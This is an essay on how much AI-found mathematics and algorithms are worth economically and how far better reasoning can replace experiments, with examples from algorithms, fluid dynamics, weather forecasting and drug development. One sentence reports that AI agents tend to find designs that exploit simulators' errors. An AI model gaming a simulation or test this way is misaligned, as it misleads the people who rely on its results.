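In practice, solvers have always done better than their guarantees. Ziegler's *Who Solved the Hirsch Conjecture?* quotes Dantzig's 1963 remark that one might expect the simplex method to be inefficient because it could wander a long way around the outside of the shape. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it does that, but businesses kept using it because their own problems weren't like these. Khachiyan's algorithm had the better guarantee but was much slower on ordinary problems, so it didn't replace the simplex method.

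But the next theoretical advance did change practice. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a polynomial algorithm that moves through the inside of the shape, and commercial solvers now include algorithms based on it alongside the simplex method. Robert Bixby, who developed a leading commercial solver, estimated that better algorithms made linear programming software about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, and that better computers made it another 1,600 times faster. The new algorithm could also change practice if engineers find an idea in it that works on ordinary problems. They would have to test it against software that people have been tuning for decades.

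### Faster in theory

Several of the other new algorithms are only slightly faster than the old ones, or are faster only on inputs that nobody has. OpenAI's first improvement on the FFT, released in October, lowered the running time from n log n to n (log n)^(1 − ε), with ε = 10^−13. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now", but added that ε might grow.

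Five days later, Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks these records, listed it at about 0.001. OpenAI's preprint of 24 November raised it to almost 0.5 and proved that no method of this general type can do better. The table shows the largest saving such records would allow at a realistic size if the algorithms were otherwise equal.

| Task | Best limit before AI | First AI improvement | Latest limit | Largest saving |
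|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of a million samples | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 10^−13) | about n (log n)^0.5 | 4.5 times |
| Multiplying two numbers of a million bits | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10^−55) | n (log n)^0.9984 | 0.5 percent |
| Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices | n^2.371 | n^2.25 | n^2.25 | 3 times |
| Finding three numbers among a million that sum to zero | n² | n^1.9992 | n^1.962 | 1.7 times |

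Everything else isn't equal because, as Maier points out, the theory behind the Fourier result counts only arithmetic operations. It leaves out moving data in and out of memory, which takes most of the time in real FFT software. Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT. The comparison for matrices is also too favorable, because most software multiplies them by the schoolbook method or something close to it, which takes about n³ steps. Methods with lower exponents have been available for decades, but they require so much extra work that they are faster only for impossibly large matrices.

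Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it outperforms others only on inputs too large to occur in practice. In October OpenAI released one for satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, which chip designers solve routinely. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, asked ChatGPT about the algorithm and learned that it tries every combination of values unless the formula has more than 10^(10^25) variables, a number far larger than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

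How much a result surprises mathematicians is a poor guide to how useful it is. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the new limit for multiplying whole numbers "utterly ridiculous", because most experts had believed that n log n was the best possible. But at a million bits, the saving is at most half a percent.

A negative result can still save effort. OpenAI's model also proved that the exponent for matrix multiplication can't go below 2.25. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. Researchers can now stop looking for a method with a lower exponent, though this will save time for only a few specialists.

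### What the Navier–Stokes result means for engineers

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate how air flows over a wing or blood through a medical device. OpenAI's result in September showed that a solution to these equations can break down, with the fluid reaching infinite speed. For *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac asked experts in fluid dynamics what this would change. Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specializes in turbulence, answered "not much". The scenario in the proof is so contrived that it almost certainly doesn't apply directly to real fluids, and engineers already treat the equations as an approximation that works within certain limits.

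According to Beroz, developing a new airplane can take a decade and $30 billion, and about half of that time and money goes to building and testing physical prototypes because simulation software isn't good enough. By that estimate, software that engineers could trust completely would save up to $15 billion and five years on each new airplane. Proving that the equations can fail in an extreme case doesn't produce such software.

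The methods in the proof might eventually help. Spencer Bryngelson of Georgia Tech told Kovac that the proof could have useful knock-on effects, though it is unclear how. In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) recorded further breakdowns, this time in fluids that no outside force is driving. These results still don't help anyone calculate the drag on a wing.

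### Where AI-found algorithms already save money

The clearest savings so far come from less famous work. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write variations of a program, an automatic test scores each one, and the best become the starting point for the next round. One of its programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise have stood idle. Another sped up a key calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

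For a company with $100 billion of computing equipment, 0.7 percent is like getting $700 million of equipment for free. That is an excellent return on a short program, but only about 0.002 percent of annual American GDP. The drop from 23 percent to 1 percent is another example of Amdahl's law, because that calculation was a small part of the training.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Mathematicians noticed this result most, but the savings Google reported came from better scheduling and from tuning code for particular chips. Google already had a use for those improvements and could run the new programs without building anything.

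Other companies may soon be able to do the same. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave language models plain descriptions of problems such as how much stock to keep in a warehouse or which products to offer. From a single request, the strongest model wrote algorithms that matched or beat the best existing method on almost every test case. These problems were precisely specified, whereas a company with a real warehouse must first work out what its problem is and collect the data. An algorithm that only matches the best published method also saves nothing for a company that already uses that method, so the gain would go to the many companies that can't afford a specialist.

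Mathematics done by people can spread just as fast when the user is an AI company. *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (Sumner, 2026) describes Polar Express, a method published in 2025 that speeds up a matrix calculation in a procedure for training AI models. A laboratory can try such a method by changing a few lines of code.

Mathematics can also be valuable by preventing losses. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the next day.

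Nobody had deployed HAWK. If it had become a standard with the flaw still in it, companies would have had to replace it later, and forgeries might have come first. The attack's expected saving is the cost of that outcome multiplied by the chance of it happening. This could be far more than $100,000, but it won't appear in growth statistics. The same skill could also break a scheme already in use, and companies would then have to spend money replacing it just to stay as safe as before.

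### What is mathematics worth as a whole?

Studies of mathematics as a whole attribute a large share of the economy to it. Deloitte (2012), in *Measuring the Economic Benefits of Mathematical Science Research in the UK*, credited mathematical science research with 2.8 million British jobs and £208 billion of output in 2010, or 16 percent of the national total. A 2022 study for the French research agency CNRS put the share at 18 percent of GDP and 13 percent of jobs. A large increase in the supply of mathematics would not necessarily raise output, even if mathematics supports a sixth of a rich economy.

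These studies add up the output of jobs in which people use mathematical methods, such as engineering, banking and software. Most of the mathematics in these jobs is old, and an engineer who uses calculus every day has little use for a new theorem in the subject. The total is therefore a very poor measure of what an economy would gain from more mathematics. It is closer to an estimate of what the economy might lose without any, though a rough one, because people would find other ways to do part of the work.

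Linear programming shows that an established method can be worth far more to industry than the answer to an open question. Airlines and refineries would lose a great deal of money without it, but not knowing the answer to the question OpenAI settled in November cost them almost nothing during the decades it was open.

Past improvements in algorithms offer a better case for large gains. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the history of 113 families of algorithms. For problems of moderate size, improvements in 30 to 43 percent of the families gave users at least as large a gain as better hardware did. The improvement was transformative in 14 percent of families, while about half barely improved.

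Computing power has been a major source of economic growth in the last half century, so matching it is impressive. But Sherry and Thompson mostly compared the theoretical number of steps, leaving out the fixed overhead that makes galactic algorithms useless. They also counted every algorithm family equally, regardless of how many people use it.

If a few results produce most of the value, most solved problems will be worth little to the economy. But an AI that solves thousands of problems is more likely to solve a valuable one. How much more likely depends on who chooses the problems. Mathematicians rank the famous ones by depth and difficulty, while a company would pick whatever is costing it money. At Binder's average of about $110 per solution, or even about $2,000 with failed attempts included, a company can afford to ask about problems far too small to interest a mathematician.

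### Does a proof supply what users need?

Users have often managed without proofs. Businesses relied on the simplex method for decades with no guarantee that it would be fast, and banks rely on RSA although nobody has proved that factoring the product of two large primes is hard. RSA also needs a way to find those primes. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for primes that is certain to be right if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Michael Rabin then replaced that assumption with random trials, each of which has at most a one in four chance of missing a number that isn't prime. After 40 trials, the chance of an error is less than one in 10^24. Tao's list of November results includes the generalized hypothesis, so Miller's test is now guaranteed to be right, but errors were already too rare to cost anyone money.

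Some mathematicians think the valuable product of their work is understanding, not proofs. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a quotation from the geometer William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis describes one of his best theorems, which was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing concepts that made it easy to state. Other researchers have since used the definitions, and a 700-page book builds on them.

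In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that computers have already taken over numerical calculation and much of algebra, and that proof is the next layer, with asking good questions and opening new fields above it. One line of a journal page could hold more different statements than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that proved each one in a microsecond would need a way to choose which ones to try. A yes-or-no question also contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it. Ord saw very little evidence that AI could find good questions, but accepted that it might learn to do so very soon.

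The histories partly support this. Dantzig gave the Air Force a new way to describe planning, as maximizing a quantity within limits, and without that description there would have been no linear program to solve. Probability theory, one of Ord's examples of a new field, later gave insurers a way to calculate premiums. Both let people outside mathematics state their problems in a form that mathematics could solve.

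Still, not every use requires understanding. A data centre can run a scheduling program even if no one knows why it works so well, and an attack that only a machine could have found can still break a signature scheme. Understanding matters more when a result from one field is to be used in another, because someone has to recognize that it applies.

AI may be able to help with this step too. Cormack spent years on a problem that Radon had solved in 1917, and an AI system trained on the literature could probably have found Radon's solution in minutes. Cormack would not have had to derive it himself, but Hounsfield would still have needed a detector, a computer and a hospital willing to try the machine.

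## How far can better reasoning take the place of experiments?

The third premise of the bottleneck argument is that more reasoning can't cheaply replace the remaining steps. Experiments are the largest of those steps in most empirical fields, so the premise depends on why researchers run them and whether a better reasoner would need fewer.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in his 2008 essay "Thinkism" that people can't solve problems just by thinking about them, so even a very smart AI couldn't think its way to taking over the world (summarized in Porcino, *Kevin Kelly on Thinkism*). The physicist Adam Frank (2026) applies the same idea to AI's results in mathematics in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* He argues that AI can help design experiments but can't anticipate what a new and clever one will reveal.

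In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning the extra output from one more unit of intelligence when other inputs stay the same. These returns can be limited by a lack of other inputs, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, constraints that come from people, and the laws of physics. Amodei expects very fast progress despite these limits, which a sceptic might also cite.

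Experiments are hard to replace for four main reasons. Existing data may fit several explanations, noise and chaos limit what anyone can infer, some processes take a fixed time, and people may demand proof of safety. Better reasoning helps much more with some of these than with others.

### When the data fit more than one explanation

In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position on their first night of looking. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet doesn't exist. Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that the irregularity occurs because Newton's law of gravity is slightly wrong. In both cases, either a hidden planet or a different law of gravity could have explained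 the recorded orbit, and astronomers had to search the sky to find out whether the planet existed.

The investor Clifford Sosin describes reasoning as what fills the gaps between a "thin scatter of facts", in a passage quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion. A good reasoner can fill those gaps in mathematics and coding, where they are predictable, but not in complex systems, where they aren't and a smarter reasoner produces no new facts. Sosin still expects AI to have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, though not overnight, according to Sébastien in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*.

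A test for AI agents, *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), contains a small version of Le Verrier's problem. An agent heats the front of a plate and has to work out how well the material conducts heat. A simulator of the plate fits the measurements almost perfectly but gives a conductivity 12 percent too low, because it leaves out a glued joint in the plate. In a simplified calculation, the resistances of the plate and the joint add up because heat has to cross both. If the joint adds 14 percent to the plate's resistance, the total is the same as for a plate with no joint and a conductivity 12 percent lower (1/1.14 ≈ 0.88).

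Better reasoning helps here. The errors left over after the fit form a pattern and reach about 25 times the noise, so a careful analyst can tell that some physics is missing. The agent can also run four more experiments and choose conditions where the simulator is more trustworthy, such as brief, gentle heating. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports that only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are reliable at their default settings when the simulator lacks real physics. These models succeed because the measurements contain a clue or a further experiment can supply one. In the simplified calculation there is no clue, so reasoning alone could not separate the joint from the plate.

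Stored data also record what happened under past conditions, so on their own they show which things occur together but not which causes which, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology*. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool meant to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in those tests the tool partly relied on doctors who had already noticed the illness.

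### Noise and chaos

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Someone who knows this can win 60 percent of bets by always choosing heads, and nobody can do better by studying past tosses. Statisticians call the remaining 40 percent irreducible error. In another passage that Noahpinion quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are already close to this limit in many areas. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

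However, the error is irreducible only for a given set of measurements. A camera that recorded how fast the coin was spinning could allow better predictions. This supports the view that new measurements are necessary, since someone would have to install the camera, but it also means that today's limit need not be permanent.

Researchers can also reduce noise by repeating a measurement, but the number of repetitions needed rises quickly because the random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of measurements. If one measurement is typically off by 10 percent, an average of 100 will be off by about 1 percent, and getting to 0.1 percent takes 10,000. A good analyst can use all the information in 100 measurements but can't get the precision of 10,000 from them.

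In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Errors in forecasts of large weather patterns double roughly every two days. If meteorologists measured today's weather 1,000 times as accurately, the error would return to its old size after about ten doublings, so the forecast would stay useful for only about 20 days longer. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster. Amodei gives the example of three bodies moving under each other's gravity, where even an extremely powerful AI could generally predict only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

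Chaos is less of an obstacle to technology than this might suggest. An aircraft designer, for example, needs to know the average drag on a wing but not the path of each swirl of air.

### Processes that take a fixed time

AI can help plant breeders predict from a crop's genes which varieties will survive a drought. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that breeders still have to grow the plants for one or more seasons in different climates to confirm the prediction. Medical researchers likewise have to wait three months to see a treatment's effect after three months.

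Some of these times can be shortened. Breeders can grow up to six generations of wheat in a year by keeping the lights on for 22 hours a day. Engineers heat parts to make them age faster. By a common rule of thumb, the speed of a chemical reaction doubles with every 10°C rise, so a part kept 30°C hotter than in normal use would go through eight years of ageing in one. But a greenhouse doesn't reproduce the conditions of a drought-stricken field, and heat may cause damage that ordinary use never would. Researchers therefore still have to run at least a few slow tests to find out whether the fast ones are reliable.

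Amodei thinks AI will find many more such shortcuts. In the short run, slow experiments limit what AI can do, but over time it may find ways around this limit, for example by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. For drugs against ageing, the most important step might be a reliable biological marker that shows within months whether a person is ageing more slowly. To trust the marker, though, researchers would need evidence that it predicts how long people live. They may get some of this evidence from stored samples of people whose later health is already known.

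### Proof that satisfies other people

The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much the driving could expand in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in other areas where mistakes have serious consequences. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow AI developers to rapidly scale up experiments on people and organizations.

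When failures are rare, we can need a lot of evidence to show that something is safe. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate p per mile, their chance of driving n miles without a death would be about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So they would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before we could be 95 percent confident that they were at least as safe. Developers can get evidence sooner from minor crashes and simulations, but only if others accept that these predict deaths.

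Anyone with a computer can check a formal proof in mathematics, but the public can't in the same way check a company's AI-generated argument that a car or a chemical is safe, even if the argument is excellent. The amount of evidence required is a choice, unlike the length of a crop's growing season. A government could accept less, and Amodei thinks that some existing rules are inefficient, including some for clinical trials.

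### How much can a better choice of experiments save?

These four reasons show that some experiments are unavoidable, but not that we need as many as we run now. Amodei argues that we should think of AI as doing everything a biologist does, not just analysing data that someone else collects. It would choose the experiments, direct robots or people to carry them out, and invent new methods of measurement.

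Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one at a time takes up to 1,023 tests. Instead, a laboratory can mix a drop from each of 512 samples and test the mixture, which rules out half of all the samples. Repeating this with the remaining samples leaves only one after ten tests, because 2^10 = 1,024. Even a superintelligence couldn't guarantee finding the infected sample with nine yes-or-no tests, since nine results have only 512 possible combinations.

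A cleverer plan also removes the wait between tests. The laboratory numbers the samples from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in binary, as a string of ten 0s and 1s. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The laboratory can then run all ten tests at once, and the results give the infected sample's number in binary, with a 1 for each positive test and a 0 for each negative one. The table shows how long each plan would take if a single test took twelve weeks, as in the battery example.

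| Plan | Most tests needed | Rounds | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1,023 | 1,023 | 235 years |
| Halving | 10 | 10 | 2.3 years |
| All separately, at once | 1,023 | 1 | 12 weeks |
| Ten mixtures, at once | 10 | 1 | 12 weeks |

Good planning cuts the number of tests a hundredfold here, but no plan takes less than twelve weeks.

Halving doesn't always work. A chemist can't test 512 salts in one battery cell, because they would react with each other and the bad ones would hide the effect of a good one. Mixing can also dilute a substance until the test no longer detects it. If several samples are infected, or if the test is sometimes wrong, the laboratory will need more than ten tests.

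When candidates can't be mixed, a better reasoner can still save tests by narrowing the list of salts, as long as the best one stays on it. Simulations can help, but Tomašev and colleagues recommend using them to filter candidates, not to replace experiments, because simulations are often crude approximations and AI agents are particularly good at finding designs that exploit the simulations' errors.

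The plan with ten mixtures also works only because the laboratory can choose every test in advance. Some tasks in *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark of simulated physics and chemistry experiments, require an AI agent to choose each experiment based on earlier readings. Suppose a treatment needs six rounds of animal experiments, each taking six months and building on the one before. The project would take three years no matter how many laboratories worked on it, but enough laboratories could complete a thousand such projects in the same three years.

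This is why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. His forecast rests mainly on new tools, such as better microscopes, cheaper genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that researchers make about one such discovery a year, and that together these discoveries arguably account for more than half of the progress in biology. He guesses that smarter researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

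Amodei offers several pieces of evidence for this. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Successful projects are often small and cheap. Many are independent, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

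Part of the delay in understanding CRISPR was a wait for data, which makes it a less clear example of what better reasoning could achieve. In 2005, researchers compared CRISPR sequences with DNA databases and recognized that bacteria use it to store pieces of viral DNA. Those databases had held far fewer viruses in the 1980s. Better reasoning might still have saved several of the later years. Success also brings researchers better equipment and more funding, which is another possible explanation for why a few people make many of the discoveries.

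### What AI replaced in weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the clearest case so far of AI prediction doing the job of an expensive simulation. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, which takes a supercomputer. GraphCast, an AI model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago, without solving physics equations. It repeats this step 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on a single specialized chip. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. In 2025 the centre began running its own AI model alongside the conventional one.

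GraphCast was trained on a record of global weather from 1979 to 2017. The record has a snapshot for every six hours, about 57,000 in all, and each covers more than a million points on the globe. The measurements came from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations, and the European centre used its physics-based model to fill the gaps. A battery laboratory that could test 100 cells at a time, for twelve weeks each, would need about 130 years to collect 57,000 results.

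The AI therefore replaced a calculation but none of the measurements. It still needs new measurements because every forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere. Forecasters also learn within hours, at no extra cost, whether a prediction was right, which makes weather forecasting more like a formal field than most empirical fields are.

Smith hopes that AI can do the same for many other phenomena. On Noahpinion he suggests there may be "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain but which an AI can learn and use. He thinks human language follows such laws and that plasma or turbulent air might too. If so, AI could replace many experiments in those fields, but only after somebody has collected the data. Language models had a vast supply of existing text, and AlphaFold had protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, but no such data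 exist for a material that nobody has made.

### What biomedical researchers expect

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications and estimated that current AI could make both cognitive and physical tasks in biomedical research about twice as fast. For a much more capable future AI, they assumed speed-ups of 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones. These figures come from the upper part of the reported range, where results often concerned a single task under favourable conditions.

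They then applied the figures to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months are biological waiting time that nothing can shorten. The table gives the project's length in months.

| | Laboratory at present speed | Laboratory 2 times as fast | Laboratory 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at present speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
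| Cognitive work 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Much faster reasoning alone makes the project about three times as fast. If laboratory work also becomes much faster, the project becomes ten times as fast, and the three months of waiting then account for 83 percent of its length. If waiting took up nine of the twelve laboratory months instead of three, the same formula would give a speed-up of only 3.8.

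The researchers also surveyed eight biomedical scientists who had led studies published in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. Their projects had taken 72 months on average, including about 20 months of laboratory work and 14 months of getting the results published. The study counts publication as cognitive work, but much of that time is spent waiting for reviewers and editors. If the other cognitive work had taken no time, but laboratory work and publication had taken just as long, the projects would have been only about 2.1 times as fast.

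The scientists were asked to imagine that everyone, including journal editors, had the more capable AI. Seven of eight thought a 25-fold speed-up in carrying out experiments was too high. They were just as doubtful about a 100-fold speed-up in some of the reasoning. Seven of eight thought it was too high for generating hypotheses, and all seven who answered thought it was too high for designing experiments. Half of the scientists found a 100-fold speed-up plausible for writing up the results.

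They also rated twelve possible limits on how much AI could speed up their research. The table lists the limits that at least half of them rated as major or crucial.

| Limit | Rated major or crucial |
|---|---|
| How quickly the scientific community absorbs the new tools | 6 of 8 |
| Need for human ethical judgment | 5 of 8 |
| Biological and physical time limits | 4 of 8 |
| Input data | 4 of 8 |
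| Human accountability | 4 of 8 |
| How quickly institutions adapt | 4 of 8 |

Most of these limits concern people and institutions more than experiments. Three scientists called biological and physical time limits crucial, and one called them insignificant, probably because their projects differed. One project required taking blood from 200 people, and another required waiting three months to see an effect.

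Eight people are too few to say much about biomedicine as a whole, and they answered before AI's results in mathematics in 2026, which might have changed some minds about hypotheses and experimental design. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the changes Amodei is counting on, such as replacing animal experiments with simulations or using AI to choose fewer experiments. One of the scientists described a project where choosing experiments better would have mattered, because the team had spent 12 months of experiments trying to optimize the wrong thing. The scientist wasn't sure that an AI with human-level intelligence would have noticed, and added that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than people do.

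## Would better reasoning bring new medicines sooner?

A new medicine usually takes more than a decade to develop, and most attempts fail. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, improve the molecule, and test it in cells and animals. They then test it in people in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results.

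AI can speed up much of the work before human trials, so its effect on medicine depends on how much of the time and money spent developing a drug goes into that work, and on whether AI also reduces later failures.

### What each stage takes

Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published the best-known model in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), using data from 13 large companies and from Lilly. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) lists the model's success rates, and *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* summarizes its costs.

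| Stage | Years | Success rate | Candidates per approved drug | Cost per approved drug ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 80% | 24.3 | 24 |
| Picking the most promising | 1.5 | 75% | 19.4 | 49 |
| Improving them | 2.0 | 85% | 14.6 | 146 |
| Animal and safety tests | 1.0 | 69% | 12.4 | 62 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | 8.6 | 128 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | 4.6 | 185 |
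| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | 1.6 | 235 |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 91% | 1.1 | 44 |
| Total | 13.5 | 4% | | 873 |

The fourth column works backwards from one approval. Regulators approve 91 percent of applications, so each approval needs 1/0.91 = 1.1 applications. Getting 1.1 applications takes 1.1/0.70 = 1.6 drugs in Phase 3, and so on up the table. Putting one drug through Phase 2 costs $40 million, so the 4.6 needed for one approval cost $185 million. Most of the money therefore goes on drugs that are never approved.

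Work before human trials accounts for $281 million of the $873 million that companies pay out, about a third, and for 5.5 of the 13.5 years. To reflect the years companies wait for a return, Paul and colleagues added a cost of capital of 11 percent a year, which raises the total to $1,778 million.

*Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* uses newer figures of 8.5 Phase 1 trials, 5.1 Phase 2 trials and 1.8 Phase 3 trials for each approval, which are close to those in the table. Estimates of the Phase 2 success rate vary more, from under 20 percent to 49 percent in the studies since 2010 that Kimmitt and Vieira reviewed. The highest comes from Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), who counted a drug as having passed Phase 2 if it reached Phase 3, even when the database listed no Phase 2 trial for it.

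Costs are less certain. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* puts the average at $704 million per drug but cites a range from $318 million to $2.8 billion. Trials for some diseases also take much longer than Paul's model assumes. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three trial phases of cancer drugs, compared with 6.5 years in the model, and a less than 5 percent chance that a drug gets through all three.

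### Faster discovery or fewer failures?

If AI made all the work before human trials free and instant, each approved drug would cost $592 million, about a third less, and take 8 years instead of 13.5. That is a 1.7-fold speedup, the limit under Amdahl's law when 41 percent of the time is eliminated.

Now suppose the early work stays as it is but half of all drugs pass Phase 2, up from 34 percent. Companies would need 3.1 drugs in Phase 2 for each approval, and fewer at every earlier stage. The cost would fall by 22 percent, to $683 million, but each successful drug would still take 13.5 years. With both changes, the cost would fall by 44 percent and the time by 41 percent.

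| Scenario | Paid out ($ million) | Including the cost of capital ($ million) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul's model | 873 | 1,778 | 13.5 |
| Work before trials is free and instant | 592 | 954 | 8 |
| Phase 2 success rises to 50% | 683 | 1,325 | 13.5 |
| Both | 492 | 765 | 8 |
| Work before trials is free and instant, and no drug fails afterwards | 245 | 345 | 8 |

The last row shows the most that perfect reasoning could achieve if every drug still had to go through trials as long and expensive as today's. A dollar of research spending would produce about 3.6 times as many drugs, or 5.2 times as many counting the cost of capital, but patients would still wait eight years for each one.

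*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: what is realistic, what are illusions?* (Bender and Cortés-Ciriano, 2021) concludes that improving success rates in human trials matters most, so good decisions about which compound to take forward are worth more than speed or low cost. This need not conflict with the table, where free discovery saves more than a better Phase 2, because the table compares the largest possible improvement in discovery with a moderate one in Phase 2.

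Bender and Cortés-Ciriano are right that reducing failures in trials saves more than an equal percentage cut in the cost of the work before them. Cutting the Phase 2 failure rate by a fifth, from 66 to 53 percent, saves $166 million per approved drug, while cutting the cost of all the work before trials by a fifth saves $56 million. Phase 2 success would have to rise from 34 to about 65 percent to save as much as eliminating the cost of that earlier work entirely.

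Some claims overstate the savings from fewer failures, though. In *AI in drug discovery*, an essay for the OECD, Szalay writes that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step would halve the total cost of a project. In Paul's model, the same reduction would cut the cost by a third, or by 39 percent including the cost of capital.

The table shows how many years a successful drug takes. A patient whose disease has no treatment may have to wait through several failures as well, because researchers who learn in Phase 2 that a target was wrong have to start again with another one. A higher success rate would shorten that wait even if each drug took just as long to develop.

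### A hundredfold fall in drugs per dollar

Early research in medicine has been getting faster and cheaper for decades. Over the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and testing a library of compounds against a protein has become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) compares these gains with the drug industry's output.

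Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold, which means the cost of a new drug doubled roughly every nine years. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. The name reverses the spelling of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

The yearly number of new drugs stayed between about 20 and 30 until around 2010 while spending grew, and it has roughly doubled since. Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the recent improvement is smaller than it sounds because many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so each has fewer eligible patients.

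Enormous gains in several early steps failed to make the whole process cheaper, which is some of the best historical evidence for the bottleneck argument. But past success caused part of the fall. When a patent expires, the drug's price often drops by about 90 percent, and more than nine in ten American prescriptions are now for generics. A new blood pressure pill has to beat good ones that cost very little. Companies have therefore moved to diseases where earlier research failed, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Trials have also become more demanding. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today, and Scannell thinks this may have been extremely productive.

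### How well laboratory models predict results in patients

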